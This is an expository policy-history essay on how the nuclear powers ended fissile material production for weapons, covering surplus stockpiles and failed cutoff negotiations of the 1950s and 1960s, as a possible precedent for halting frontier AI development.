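# Nuclear production halts, surplus stockpiles and the prospect of a halt to frontier AI

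## What is a production halt, and when is a stockpile surplus?

Every nuclear weapon contains fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this means plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Neither occurs naturally in a form that a weapon could use, so each nuclear power has had to build an industry to make them. Between 1987 and 1996 the five oldest nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union and then Russia, Britain, France and China) ended their remaining production for weapons but kept their weapons. Four of them declared that they had stopped. China has not declared a halt, but the Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance* reports that it is widely believed to have stopped too.

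These halts are a possible precedent for a frontier halt, in which developers would stop building AI more capable than what exists but existing models would stay in use. One objection is that the nuclear halts required little sacrifice. Arsenals were shrinking and the five states already held more material than they needed. A state's willingness to stop making something it has too much of does not show that it would give up something it still wants. Testing this objection requires knowing how a government comes to hold more than it needs, which depends first on some physical facts about the materials.

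A production halt is any end to making fissile material for weapons, whether or not the government announces it. A moratorium is a production halt that a government has declared publicly but that no treaty makes binding. A cutoff is an agreed ban on producing fissile material for weapons, which leaves existing stocks in place. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2008) that a cutoff treaty would turn the present moratorium into a legal commitment.

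A country can halt production for weapons and still make plutonium. Russia stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1994, but three of its reactors kept making it until 2008 or 2010 because they also supplied heat and electricity (Podvig 2011, *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*). Under a 1997 agreement with the United States, Russia may not use plutonium from this later period in weapons.

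### Making the materials, and keeping them

Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with its own atomic weight) that sustains the chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is about one percent heavier and behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants have to separate the two by weight. Older plants pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Newer ones spin the gas in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. Uranium is classed as highly enriched (HEU) if it is at least 20 percent uranium-235, and weapons usually use about 90 percent.

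Plutonium is made in reactors, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of this plutonium absorbs further neutrons and becomes heavier isotopes that weapon designers do not want. A remotely operated, heavily shielded chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the rest of the spent fuel. The difficulty of producing HEU and plutonium remains the main technical barrier to getting nuclear weapons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2022*. A production halt therefore limits how many weapons a state short of material can build.

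A nuclear weapon needs little fissile material. The Hiroshima bomb held about 60 kg of uranium and the Nagasaki bomb 6 kg of plutonium. The United States has declassified that 4 kg of plutonium is enough for a more modern device. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that Cold War thermonuclear warheads contained an average of about 4 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of HEU each, based on dividing the two superpowers' total weapon stocks by the number of warheads they deployed in the 1980s. The National Academies, advising the American government in 1994, also used 4 kg of plutonium per weapon as a planning figure. The actual figures for American warheads are secret.

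Warheads leave service when a newer type replaces them or a government cuts its forces, and the metal inside is then almost as good as new. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stockpile loses only about 3 percent of it in a thousand years, according to *Rethinking Plutonium* (1992), a critical review of the American weapons plants by the Energy Research Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Uranium-235 decays far more slowly. Impurities build up in plutonium, but a chemical plant can remove them, and the American weapons complex had been recycling old warheads into new ones since the 1950s.

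The pit, the shaped plutonium core of a warhead, is more delicate than plutonium as a material, because radioactive decay slowly damages the metal from within. But *Plutonium Aging* (2026), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, found that the plutonium in the stockpile appears to be ageing slowly and that the changes so far do not cast doubt on present performance. In 2006 the same group put the minimum life of most pit types at more than a century, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026). A pit that failed would still contain about 4 kg of plutonium that could be recast. By 1998 about 10,000 pits were in storage at Pantex, the Texas plant that dismantles American warheads, according to *Problems and Progress in Managing Plutonium* (1998) by GAO, Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office.

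Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen, not a fissile material. Just before detonation, a warhead injects it with another heavy form of hydrogen into the hollow pit, which multiplies the force of the fission explosion roughly tenfold. Its half-life is 12.3 years, so warheads need continual replenishment, as the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) (2026), which runs the American weapons plants, explains. American power reactors irradiate special rods to produce tritium, and workers in South Carolina heat the rods to drive out the gas. A state can store plutonium for generations, but a tritium stockpile shrinks by about 5.5 percent a year, and GAO counted this decay among the drawbacks of an overly large reserve. This difference makes tritium a useful test of whether surplus explains the halts.

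### Stock, flow, requirement and surplus

A stock is the amount of material a state holds at a given moment, inside warheads and out. A flow is the amount it adds or removes in a year. The requirement is the amount a government judges its planned arsenal and reserves to need, and the surplus is whatever the stock contains beyond that:

surplus = stock − requirement

A production halt stops new production but does not itself reduce the existing stockpile. The surplus is the amount held beyond what is required, so it can still grow after a halt if the requirement falls.

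A state that dismantles 1,500 warheads a year, each with about 4 kg of plutonium, recovers 6 tonnes of plutonium annually. By Podvig's figures, one of the large Soviet production reactors made about 500 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, so dismantlement at this pace yields as much plutonium as twelve such reactors. At 25 kg of HEU per warhead, the state also recovers 37.5 tonnes of HEU a year. This pace is realistic, since American dismantlement rose from 280 warheads in 1987 to 1,573 in 1991. At 4 kg each, the warheads dismantled in 1991 contained 6.3 tonnes of plutonium.

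Dismantling 1,500 warheads creates no plutonium, but it can add up to 6 tonnes to the surplus, depending on what the government does next. If it builds no new warheads and lowers its requirement to match, the surplus grows by the full 6 tonnes. If it builds 300, they use 1.2 tonnes and leave 4.8. If it replaces all 1,500, the surplus does not grow, but the government still needs no reactor except to replace small processing losses. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which made the material for American warheads, announced in March 1990 that retired weapons and accumulated residues could cover its whole plutonium requirement.

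Whether plutonium counts as surplus depends on how much is required, and that requirement is partly a matter of judgment. In the United States the military decides how many warheads of each type it wants, DOE works out how much plutonium they take, and the president approves the result. GAO's *Plutonium Needs, Costs, and Management Programs* (1997) found a technical basis for the amount of plutonium in active warheads, but none for the amounts in spare warheads kept in case of reliability problems or in a strategic reserve for building replacements. Officials had assumed that every active warhead would fail and wanted a backup for each. They called this prudent, and GAO did not dispute that some reserve was. One DOE official added that cuts in the active stockpile might only move plutonium into the inactive stockpile or the reserve. If so, the requirement would not fall, and retiring warheads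 would create no official surplus.

Governments can also change their minds later. A stockpile is surplus only relative to a government's plans, and the material lasts much longer than the plans do. The National Academies warned in 1994 that there would be a risk of rebuilding for as long as retired warheads and the material in them remained in usable form. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), France has since said that it will make new weapons, as necessary, from material it recovered when it shrank its arsenal in the 1990s, and Russia formally left its agreement to dispose of weapon plutonium in October 2025.

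### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The objection that states gave up little by halting production contains four separate claims, about timing, cause, sacrifice and prediction. Evidence for one often does not support another.

The timing claim, that each state stopped production after it already had a surplus, can be checked against dates and documents. A planning paper from before the halt that showed a shortage of material would count against the claim, as would a halt made while the state's planned arsenal was still growing. Outside estimates made decades later are of limited help, because they give the size of the stock but not the requirement officials were working to at the time.

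A surplus may precede a halt without causing it. The claim that states stopped because they had a surplus would be weaker if the records showed that officials closed plants over accidents, budgets or diplomacy without considering how much material they had. It would also be weaker if states had kept producing for years after meeting their requirement, since surplus alone would then not have been enough to stop them. The reasons a state stopped production may also differ from the reasons it did not resume. Podvig cites the huge excess of HEU from the shrinking Soviet stockpile to explain why production apparently never resumed after 1988, which leaves open why it ended.

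The cost claim holds that the states gave up very little by stopping. Pakistan, which has long opposed a cutoff that leaves existing stocks alone, makes this claim about others. In a 2025 statement at the United Nations, it called a cutoff treaty "cost-free" for its principal advocates. Its deputy representative there, Usman Iqbal Jadoon, said that states with several tonnes in excess do not need to produce, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan rejects as 'flawed' proposed treaty banning production of fissile material*. Pakistan has an interest in belittling its opponents' restraint, but it may still be right. Better evidence would come from the states that stopped. The claim would be weaker if weapon programmes had ended for lack of material, if military chiefs had fought the halt, or if a government had later paid to restart production.

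The prediction that no state will halt without a surplus does not follow from the other three claims, even if all three hold for all five states. If all five had a surplus when they stopped, they show that a surplus can be enough for a halt, but not that it is necessary, because there is no state without one to compare them with. A single clear case of a state that stopped while it still wanted more would refute the prediction as a strict law, while many cases of states that wanted more and kept producing would support it as a tendency. Anyone who argues from the nuclear halts that governments will not stop frontier AI is relying on this prediction, and needs evidence from outside the five states to support it.

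### A simple rule, for illustration

Suppose that a state goes on producing as long as

b + a > r + c

Here b is the state's own gain from having more material, a is what it would lose if it stopped and a rival went on alone, r is the harm that production may do to the producer, and c is the expense. The rule is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the four terms for any state, and their values for AI are a separate problem. But the rule helps separate considerations that are easily confused.

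A surplus lowers b by definition, because material beyond the requirement adds little or no military value. It also lowers a. A rival that produces alone is a danger if it turns its new material into warheads that the first state cannot answer, but a state with a surplus can answer from its stockpile without restarting a reactor. If the rival has a surplus too, more material does not help it build more warheads, because material is not what limits its arsenal. So a falls furthest when both sides have more material than they can use.

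Once b and a are both near zero, even modest values of r and c are enough to justify a halt, and in the nuclear case they were large. Producing plutonium is costly. According to GAO, DOE expected in the mid-1990s to spend nearly $229 billion over 75 years on cleaning up land, buildings and equipment from weapons production. Much of that bill was for damage already done, but it gives an idea of what further production might add. A state in this position can stop alone. It needs no inspectors, because a rival that cheated would do it little harm.

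A verified joint halt, in which each party can check that the other has stopped, removes a from the rule, because the rival no longer continues alone, and leaves b unchanged. Some invented numbers show when this makes a difference.

| Position of the state | b | a | r + c | With no agreement | With a verified joint halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well short of its requirement | 6 | 4 | 5 | produces (10 > 5) | produces (6 > 5) |
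| Close to its requirement | 3 | 4 | 5 | produces (7 > 5) | stops (3 < 5) |
| Holding a large surplus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | stops (1 < 5) | stops (0.5 < 5) |

Inspection changes the outcome only in the middle row, where r + c is larger than b but smaller than b + a. A state with a large surplus does not need an agreement to stop producing, and a state that badly wants more material will keep producing even if it is offered one.

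Pakistan seems to belong in the top row. In a 2014 speech quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014), its ambassador Zamir Akram opposed any treaty that ended future production without dealing with existing stocks, citing the regional imbalance in stocks. An inspected cutoff would stop India from adding to its stock but wouldn't reduce what it already holds, and as long as Pakistan wants to narrow the gap in stocks, its b stays high.

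The rule omits the diplomatic credit a state may win by halting, and the workers and managers who will defend a plant. A more serious weakness is that one can always fit the rule after the fact, by inferring from the halt that b must have been low. Only evidence of the requirement from before the halt avoids this problem. The two sides of the inequality can also change at the same time. The Energy Research Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council describe how dismantlement in the United States sped up in the same years that safety and environmental problems closed one ageing plant after another, bringing production to a standstill by late 1989. The gain from more plutonium was falling while the harm and expense of making it were rising, and one cannot tell from the dates alone which of the two stopped the reactors.

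## Why did proposals to stop production fail in the 1950s and 1960s?

Governments discussed an agreed end to production for three decades before production ended. The United States proposed a cutoff at the United Nations in January 1957 and kept some version of the offer open until the end of the 1960s. No agreement resulted, but good evidence survives because American officials recorded, decades before the halts, how much material they thought they needed. Burr (2010), in *We can't go on the way we are*, collected many of their papers for the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified records. Nearly all the papers are American, so they provide only second-hand information about Soviet motives.

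### Eisenhower's first offers

On 1 March 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin. He offered to work out arrangements under which future production of nuclear material anywhere in the world would no longer add to weapon stockpiles, according to a chronology in the online document archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, turned the offer into a plan. Under it, international inspectors would monitor all production from July 1957, and states could use or store the new material only for non-weapons purposes.

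Stassen brought the plan to a meeting on 11 September 1956, summarized in White House (1956). Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the material, said that the United States had to go on stockpiling for about two more years at least, although the commission was already making in a month what it had once made in a year. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the country was short of defensive weapons and that the Chiefs would have to revise all their war plans if stockpiling stopped within two years.

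Eisenhower did not dispute the shortage that Strauss and Radford described, but he disapproved of their conclusion and said that some other way had to be found. He thought the cost to the economy was reason enough, and he also feared that many more nations would build nuclear weapons and then want ever more of them. He wanted to stop production even though his senior military adviser said that the stock was too small, which counts against the view that governments stop making only what they no longer want.

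This counterexample is weak, though. Production would have ended only after an inspection system was working, and Radford doubted that a reliable one would ever be practical. Stassen promised in his paper that the United States would always keep a very substantial nuclear capability, and Eisenhower told Radford to keep planning as if there would be no agreement. Meanwhile, Burr notes, American plants went from making enough material for about 140 weapons in 1950–51 to enough for over 7,000 a year by 1960.

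The requirement also grew. At a later meeting of the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles reported that the armed forces' minimum needs for small battlefield weapons would continue to exceed the plutonium available. Eisenhower smiled and replied that he was at least certain Quarles would not reduce the requirements, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 383d NSC Meeting*.

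The early offers were harder to accept because they tied the cutoff to other arms limits. In August 1957 the United States, Britain, Canada and France put the cutoff into a package with limits on armed forces and nuclear tests, and insisted that the parts were inseparable. The Soviet Union rejected the package and called for an absolute prohibition of nuclear weapons, which the United States would not consider. In March 1958 Philip Farley, the State Department's specialist on atomic energy, suggested offering the cutoff separately. Some of the agencies that commented on his review had concerns other than arms control. The Atomic Energy Commission objected to any version that closed plants, because it expected civilian demand for the material. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) proposed a short American stoppage to put pressure on the Soviet Union.

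In April 1958 Britain told the State Department that even a temporary shutdown of its nuclear plants could ruin the economy, because the country badly needed the electricity. A month later it said it could accept a properly verified cutoff if Washington would "provide us with the material needed to complete our weapons program". An agreement signed that July, with a follow-up in 1959, opened the way to exchanges of weapon designs, fissile material and tritium. Britain plainly had no surplus in 1958. It was willing to stop making material for weapons as long as it could get the material from someone else, so it was offering to give up plants while keeping its entire planned arsenal.

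### The debate of February 1960

Eisenhower's government had to decide what to propose at a summit with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France, planned for Paris in May 1960. In January, a joint State and Defense Department study led by the Boston lawyer Charles Coolidge advised against negotiating a cutoff for the time being, because American forces needed more material. The Joint Chiefs agreed, and their chairman, General Nathan Twining, wrote to Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates with their views. *Memorandum From Twining to Gates* (Twining, 1960) listed an end to the production of nuclear materials among the "unsound commitments" that came from caring too much about what could be negotiated. The Chiefs wanted to keep the American advantage in stockpile and delivery systems until Communist forces had shrunk too much to win a war, or until an international peacekeeping arrangement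 could be trusted with American security.

Secretary of State Christian Herter did not expect to change the Chiefs' minds. In a telephone call a few days before the council met, Gates told him that neither he nor the Chiefs had enough facts to reach a sound conclusion. Herter answered that more study would not solve the problem, since the Chiefs would oppose a cutoff anyway. He said that presidents and diplomats had publicly backed the idea, and that the government would have to support it unless it really ran against the national interest. Gates promised to find out what figures his own staff had, according to the State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Herter and Gates*.

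At the council on 18 February, Herter argued that the United States had about ten times as much material as the Soviet Union, and that a cutoff would preserve this lead and slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. His policy planning chief, Gerard Smith, had also given him the argument that there was already more than enough material for the retaliatory missions of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. Gates and Twining replied that the country still had to build warheads for air defence and for shooting down missiles, which would take large amounts of material.

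Both departments could have been right about the stock, because it could be ample for retaliation and still too small for a large programme of defensive warheads. They disagreed about which weapons the country ought to have, so a better inventory would not have settled the argument.

Eisenhower sided with Herter. He called Gates's objections "one-sided and in a vacuum" because inspectors would gain broad access to the Soviet Union and end much of its secrecy. Farley recorded afterwards, in *Memorandum From Farley to Merchant*, that the United States would agree to a cutoff immediately, subject only to agreement on inspection and its effective installation.

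Tritium's decay complicated the case for stopping production. Twining had already warned Gates's predecessor, in *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, that the stockpile would deteriorate if production were suspended. Coolidge had told the council that this would make American delivery systems useless within four or five years. State Department officials thought he was wrong, and a stockpile would in fact lose only about a quarter of its tritium in five years. Eisenhower was prepared to give up tritium production if necessary, since Soviet weapons would lose effectiveness too. His officials were more worried, and in March they removed tritium from the proposal. A year later, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff*, an expert panel under James Perkins, the president of Cornell University, judged that losing tritium would probably hurt the United States more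 than the Soviet Union. Later versions of the American offer also left tritium out.

Eisenhower proposed the cutoff to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a few weeks after the council met. Khrushchev answered that it would not reduce the danger of nuclear war. The Paris summit then collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In August the United States offered to set aside 30,000 kg of uranium-235 for peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same. That is enough for roughly 1,300 average Cold War warheads. In September Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the two countries could also close major plants one for one. Neither offer led to an agreement.

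### Why Moscow refused

The clearest Soviet explanation comes from February 1964, just after President Lyndon Johnson renewed the American proposal at the disarmament conference in Geneva. According to the American cable, the chief Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, why anyone should expect Moscow to accept when the United States had been producing these materials for five years longer. A cutoff would have made the American lead permanent. A Pentagon background paper had already estimated in November 1961 that the Soviet Union would refuse because it "has not yet met its stockpile requirements". Burr compares the Soviet position at the time with Pakistan's today.

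Foster replied that the United States was willing to move more of its existing material to peaceful uses than it asked of the Soviet Union. The cable does not record an answer from Tsarapkin, but arithmetic suggests why the offer would not have satisfied him. In 1962 American officials had estimated that equal transfers would empty the Soviet stockpile before the American one. Washington later proposed a ratio of 60 to 40. If the United States held 300 units of material and the Soviet Union 100, the three-to-one lead that the Joint Chiefs projected for 1963, transfers of 60 and 40 units would leave them with 240 and 60, and the American lead would rise to four to one. To keep the lead at three to one, the United States would have had to give up three units for every Soviet one.

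Moscow also disliked inspection. The Perkins panel thought a reliable system would need 350 technical staff inside the Soviet Union, with access to any site they suspected of secret production. The system would cost about $10 million a year and, with strong intelligence support, should keep each year's Soviet cheating below 2 percent of the 1963 stockpile, which the panel considered a small military risk. Eisenhower saw such access as a benefit in itself, and Soviet leaders had reason to object to it on the same grounds. In March 1964 their ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, described traditional Soviet policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

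Either objection would have been enough for Moscow to refuse, and the American papers cannot show which mattered more. Later events suggest that the stockpile mattered a good deal. In 1965 Foster's agency thought that the Soviet Union could catch up during the 1970s. In 1982, long after the subject had dropped off Washington's agenda, Moscow itself proposed a cutoff at the General Assembly in response to President Reagan's military build-up.

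The 1982 proposal may have been propaganda, and so may the American ones. In June 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, thought it "unlikely" that a cutoff would get anywhere with the Soviets, "but our public posture would be improved". Officials who expect a refusal can offer a lot, so the American proposals are poor evidence of how much the United States would have given up. The Soviet refusal is better evidence that a government short of material will not agree to stop, because refusing did nothing for Moscow's public image.

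### Two papers by the Joint Chiefs

In 1961 John F. Kennedy's new administration reconsidered a production cutoff. The Perkins panel reported in April and reached two conclusions that seem to contradict each other. Planned uses of nuclear weapons would soon exceed the stockpile the United States expected to have by July 1963, so a cutoff on that date would leave the military with fewer weapons than its plans required. But long-range forces assigned between 25 and 50 percent of the 1963 stockpile could kill an estimated 20 to 40 percent of the Soviet population, even after a large surprise attack. The panel did not say whether this was enough for deterrence. It noted "with deep concern" that nobody had studied the net military effect of a cutoff.

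The Joint Chiefs did the study that July. Seven years later they answered much the same question again, and reached the opposite conclusion.

| | July 1961 | August 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Would a cutoff leave the United States worse off relative to the Soviet Union? | Would the material in hand meet forecast American weapon requirements? |
| Soviet stock | A third of the American one by July 1963 | Uncertain, with a possible error of 30 to 40 percent in estimates of past production |
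| Conclusion | A cutoff "would not be disadvantageous" | A cutoff "would not be in the national interest" at this time |

The 1961 paper expected a cutoff to benefit the United States in battlefield weapons and missile defence. Eighteen months earlier, Twining had argued against a cutoff on the ground that it would leave American missile defence programmes short of fissile material. The Chiefs now cited missile defence as a reason to support a cutoff, because they expected Soviet programmes to face a greater shortage.

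The Chiefs still did not support a cutoff. They required effective verification, the freedom to modernise existing weapons, continued tritium production and an effective ban on nuclear tests. Less than three weeks after the study, General Lyman Lemnitzer, who had succeeded Twining as chairman, told Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara that several of the necessary conditions were politically or technically out of reach (Lemnitzer 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 9*). He wanted reductions in armed forces to come first. The study also assumed that the informal pause in nuclear testing would last, and by its own account renewed Soviet tests would nullify its results. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

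The 1968 paper followed the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Foster's agency wanted to renew the offer of a cutoff to show that Washington took this commitment seriously, and it had an interagency study under way of whether a cutoff would benefit the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1968) asked McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, to end the study. They argued that too much was unknown, including how much material the Soviet Union put into each weapon and how well its missile defences would work. They conceded that in 1965 one could still have judged a cutoff advantageous within a reasonable margin of risk. They wanted the main test from then on to be whether the material available on the day of the cutoff would meet the nation's forecast weapon requirements.

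The two tests can give different answers for the same stockpile. A country that holds 90 units against a requirement of 100 fails the 1968 test, but if its rival holds 30, it has the three-to-one lead that satisfied the Chiefs in 1961. A government that considers only its relative position can favour a cutoff while it is short of material, as long as its rival has even less. Under the 1968 test, it must have all the material it expects to need before it stops. The Chiefs had in effect proposed the link between surplus and halting as a rule of policy about twenty years before anyone used it to explain the halts. The 1968 test also depended on a forecast of requirements that the armed services did much to shape.

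The timing is also somewhat suspicious, because the Chiefs dropped the relative test just as it was becoming less favourable to the United States. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1961 to 1971, later wrote that interest in a cutoff had waned because the ratio of American to Soviet stocks "was diminishing rapidly". The Chiefs may still have believed in the new test, since it is reasonable to worry about an estimate that could be wrong by 40 percent. But the American lead could as easily have been larger than estimated as smaller.

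The draft study that the Chiefs wanted to end, which Foster's agency called Project Impact, had already concluded that the United States would keep its assured destruction capability (its ability to devastate the Soviet Union even after absorbing a first strike) under the cutoffs it considered. A footnote to the published memorandum records this finding, but the State Department's historians could not find the report itself. By that finding, the United States could have stopped production in 1968 and still deterred the Soviet Union, but the Chiefs would not say that it could stop and still fill every forecast requirement. A historian who says that the United States had a surplus of material by the late 1960s is therefore taking one agency's side in a dispute that the government did not resolve.

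At a National Security Council meeting in March 1969, Smith, now head of the arms control agency, said that the United States still had "quite an edge". General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, questioned this, and Seaborg doubted that a cutoff was feasible soon, given the Pentagon's needs. President Richard Nixon did not want to withdraw the proposal but had no interest in pursuing it. He said to "let it rest there", and nobody pressed the matter further.

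American production was shrinking throughout this period. By Burr's account, the United States stopped making HEU for weapons in 1964. It closed one of the plutonium separation plants at Hanford, in Washington State, in 1967, and a production reactor at Savannah River, in South Carolina, in 1968. The Chiefs were thus opposing a ban while production was already falling. A treaty would have taken away the government's freedom to start again, and protecting that freedom was probably a large part of the Chiefs' aim in 1968. The illustrative rule in the previous section leaves out the value of this freedom, which also helps to explain why the one joint step of the period took the form it did.

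### The parallel cuts of April 1964

In his State of the Union address of January 1964, Johnson said that the United States must not stockpile arms beyond its needs, even without an agreement. He announced a 25 percent cut in the production of enriched uranium and the closure of four plutonium reactors. On 20 April he ordered a further reduction in enriched uranium over four years. Together with the earlier steps, it would lower plutonium production by 20 percent and enriched uranium production by 40 percent, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the announcement. Seaborg had recommended the new cut in a letter of 13 February, which the White House released the same day. Johnson was thus publicly making the surplus argument, that the country had all it needed, four years before the Chiefs declined to say that the stock was sufficient.

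Johnson also tried to use the closures diplomatically. Seaborg's account of a White House meeting that January, printed in the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, describes a plan to offer international verification of reactor shutdowns that were "already scheduled". The three reactors at Hanford raised no great difficulty, but the one at Savannah River was essentially the same as four others that would keep operating, so a visitor could learn about them from its construction. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and McNamara asked whether inspectors might just stand in the door to see if anyone was working, or measure the electricity going in. Seaborg said this would be fine. He added that the United States might want to restart the reactors, and the others agreed that the president's statement allowed for it. The offer required little of the United States, because the commission had already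 decided to close the reactors, the inspectors would see almost nothing, and the government could reverse the decision.

The Soviet side of the exchange was vaguer. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev agreed to make a parallel statement on the same day and promised to stop building two large new plutonium reactors. If each would have matched the large Soviet reactors already in service, cancelling them gave up about a tonne of plutonium a year, enough for some 250 warheads. He gave no figure for the reduction in uranium-235. He wrote that the Soviet Union would decide its size by looking at the total output of the NATO countries, and complained that he knew nothing of French plans. He called the step useful but limited, and "not a disarmament measure".

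Khrushchev made this promise in April, two months after Tsarapkin had turned down a cutoff. The two positions are consistent, because a cutoff would have preserved the American lead, while the promise left Moscow free to keep narrowing it.

Britain joined in the next day. Its prime minister, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, told the House of Commons that his government had already adjusted its supplies of fissile material to the minimum that would maintain the British deterrent and meet "all our defence requirements for the foreseeable future". Britain was gradually ending military plutonium production. Jo Grimond, the Liberal leader, asked whether nobody would police the agreement. Douglas-Home replied that nobody had thought inspection necessary: "It suits everybody, so nobody will be tempted to break it" (Hansard (1964), the official record of debates). The illustrative rule gives the same result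 for states with a large surplus.

Britain's needs were less settled than Douglas-Home suggested. In June 1964, when the United States was preparing a plan for verifying a cutoff, British officials said privately that they could not support one, for "well known reasons". Burr takes these to be Britain's continued dependence on American fissile material. Douglas-Home had told the Commons about one part of this arrangement, the exchange of plutonium from Britain's civil reactors for American uranium-235. Britain could describe its requirements as met partly because the United States was helping to meet them, much as Britain had asked in 1958, and it was wary of a treaty that might interfere with that help.

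### Whether the cuts were real

The United States did make its reductions, and it stopped producing HEU for weapons altogether that year. Evidence of what the Soviet Union did comes from its four enrichment plants, whose capacity Podvig reconstructed from Russian accounts of when each one opened and changed its equipment. He measured capacity in separative work units, which express the effort of separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. By his figures, it takes about 210 units to produce one kilogram of 90 percent HEU, so a capacity of a million units a year could yield nearly 5 tonnes a year if used for nothing else.

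| Enrichment plant | Capacity in the early 1960s (million units a year) | Capacity around 1970–71 (million units a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Angarsk | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Zelenogorsk | opened in 1962 and still under construction | 3.0 |
| Seversk | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Soviet enrichment capacity at least doubled in the seven years after Khrushchev's promise. It grew at three of the four plants. At the fourth, Seversk, it stayed level until 1973, when managers began to replace the old equipment there too. A new centrifuge plant at Novouralsk opened in stages between 1964 and 1966 and raised capacity there by about 40 percent. The first centrifuges at Zelenogorsk started in June 1964, two months after the promise.

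Soviet enrichment plants made fuel for submarines and power stations as well as HEU for weapons, and some may have run below capacity. But most of the civilian demand in Podvig's estimates came after the late 1960s. The standard Soviet power reactors did not start up until 1972, and exports of enrichment services to Western Europe also began in the 1970s. Some of the new capacity may have gone into fuel for those first reactors, made a year or two before it was needed. The rest of the new capacity in the late 1960s was probably used for weapons.

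Podvig lists no Soviet plutonium production reactor completed after 1965, which fits the Soviet promise to cancel two such reactors. The twelve existing reactors kept running until at least the late 1980s, so the cancellation limited growth but did not reduce existing production.

This doesn't prove that Khrushchev broke his word. Douglas-Home told the Commons that Washington and Moscow were reducing their "planned production", and a country can reduce its plans and still produce more every year. The Soviet pledge on uranium gave no figure or starting point, so no later level of production could have violated it. Plant records show that the United States, which had enough by its president's account, did cut production. The Soviet Union was behind by its own negotiator's account, and after promising to cut uranium production it at least doubled its enrichment capacity.

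## How much material did each state hold when it stopped?

About a quarter of a century after Khrushchev's promise, the Soviet Union stopped making uranium for weapons, and by 1996 the United States, Britain and France had stopped too. To judge whether each state had a surplus when it stopped, we need to know the date, its stock on that date and how much its government thought it needed. The dates are fairly well established. The United States and Britain have published their stocks, but the figures for Russia and France are estimates by outsiders. There is much less evidence of how much each government thought it needed, and most of it is American.

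### The United States

The United States stopped producing HEU for weapons in 1964, while its arsenal was still growing. The Pentagon's declassified count rises from about 29,500 warheads that year to a peak of 31,255 in 1967, so at least one state halted production before its arsenal began to shrink. This halt may still fit the timing claim, since President Johnson said in 1964 that the country had all it needed, though the Joint Chiefs would not say so even four years later. Enrichment plants went on making HEU for other uses, chiefly warship fuel, which is probably why the Arms Control Association gives 1992 as the American end date. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*, American plants made 1,045.4 tonnes in all, and the country still held 740.7 tonnes in September 1996.

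The plutonium halt came much later and left better evidence. On 23 February 1988 the energy secretary, John Herrington, testified about his decision to put the N Reactor, the last plutonium reactor at Hanford, on standby. "We're awash in plutonium," he said. "We have more than we need." Cochran and Reicher quoted him a month later in *Concerning the Draft Environmental Impact Statement on the Special Isotope Separation Facility* (1988). They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and were trying to stop a new plutonium plant in Idaho, so the remark helped their case. Herrington also had a reason to stress abundance, because he was defending his decision. But his under secretary conceded separately that two years without plutonium production "would not have a negative impact" on national defence.

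Three reactors at Savannah River were still running when Herrington spoke. Safety problems closed them later that year, ending American plutonium production. The official admission of a surplus therefore came before production ended, though only by months, which supports the timing claim.

The surplus was modest, however. Cochran and Reicher estimated the stock at about 100 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, with 85 percent of it in some 23,400 warheads. They put the reserve at more than 5 tonnes and attributed it to bad forecasts. DOE based its production on the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Memorandum, a classified annual plan for building and retiring warheads. Senator Mark Hatfield had reported in 1987 that one five-year projection of new warheads was an average of 35 percent too high.

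The United States had plenty of plutonium largely because a planned build-up of its arsenal had not happened. In 1983 DOE expected the whole arsenal to grow by 13 percent within about five years, but it shrank by 3 percent. If the forecast had been right, the country would have had about 3,900 more warheads. At Cochran and Reicher's average of 3.6 kg of plutonium per warhead, these would have required 14 tonnes, leaving a shortage of 9 tonnes instead of a reserve of 5.

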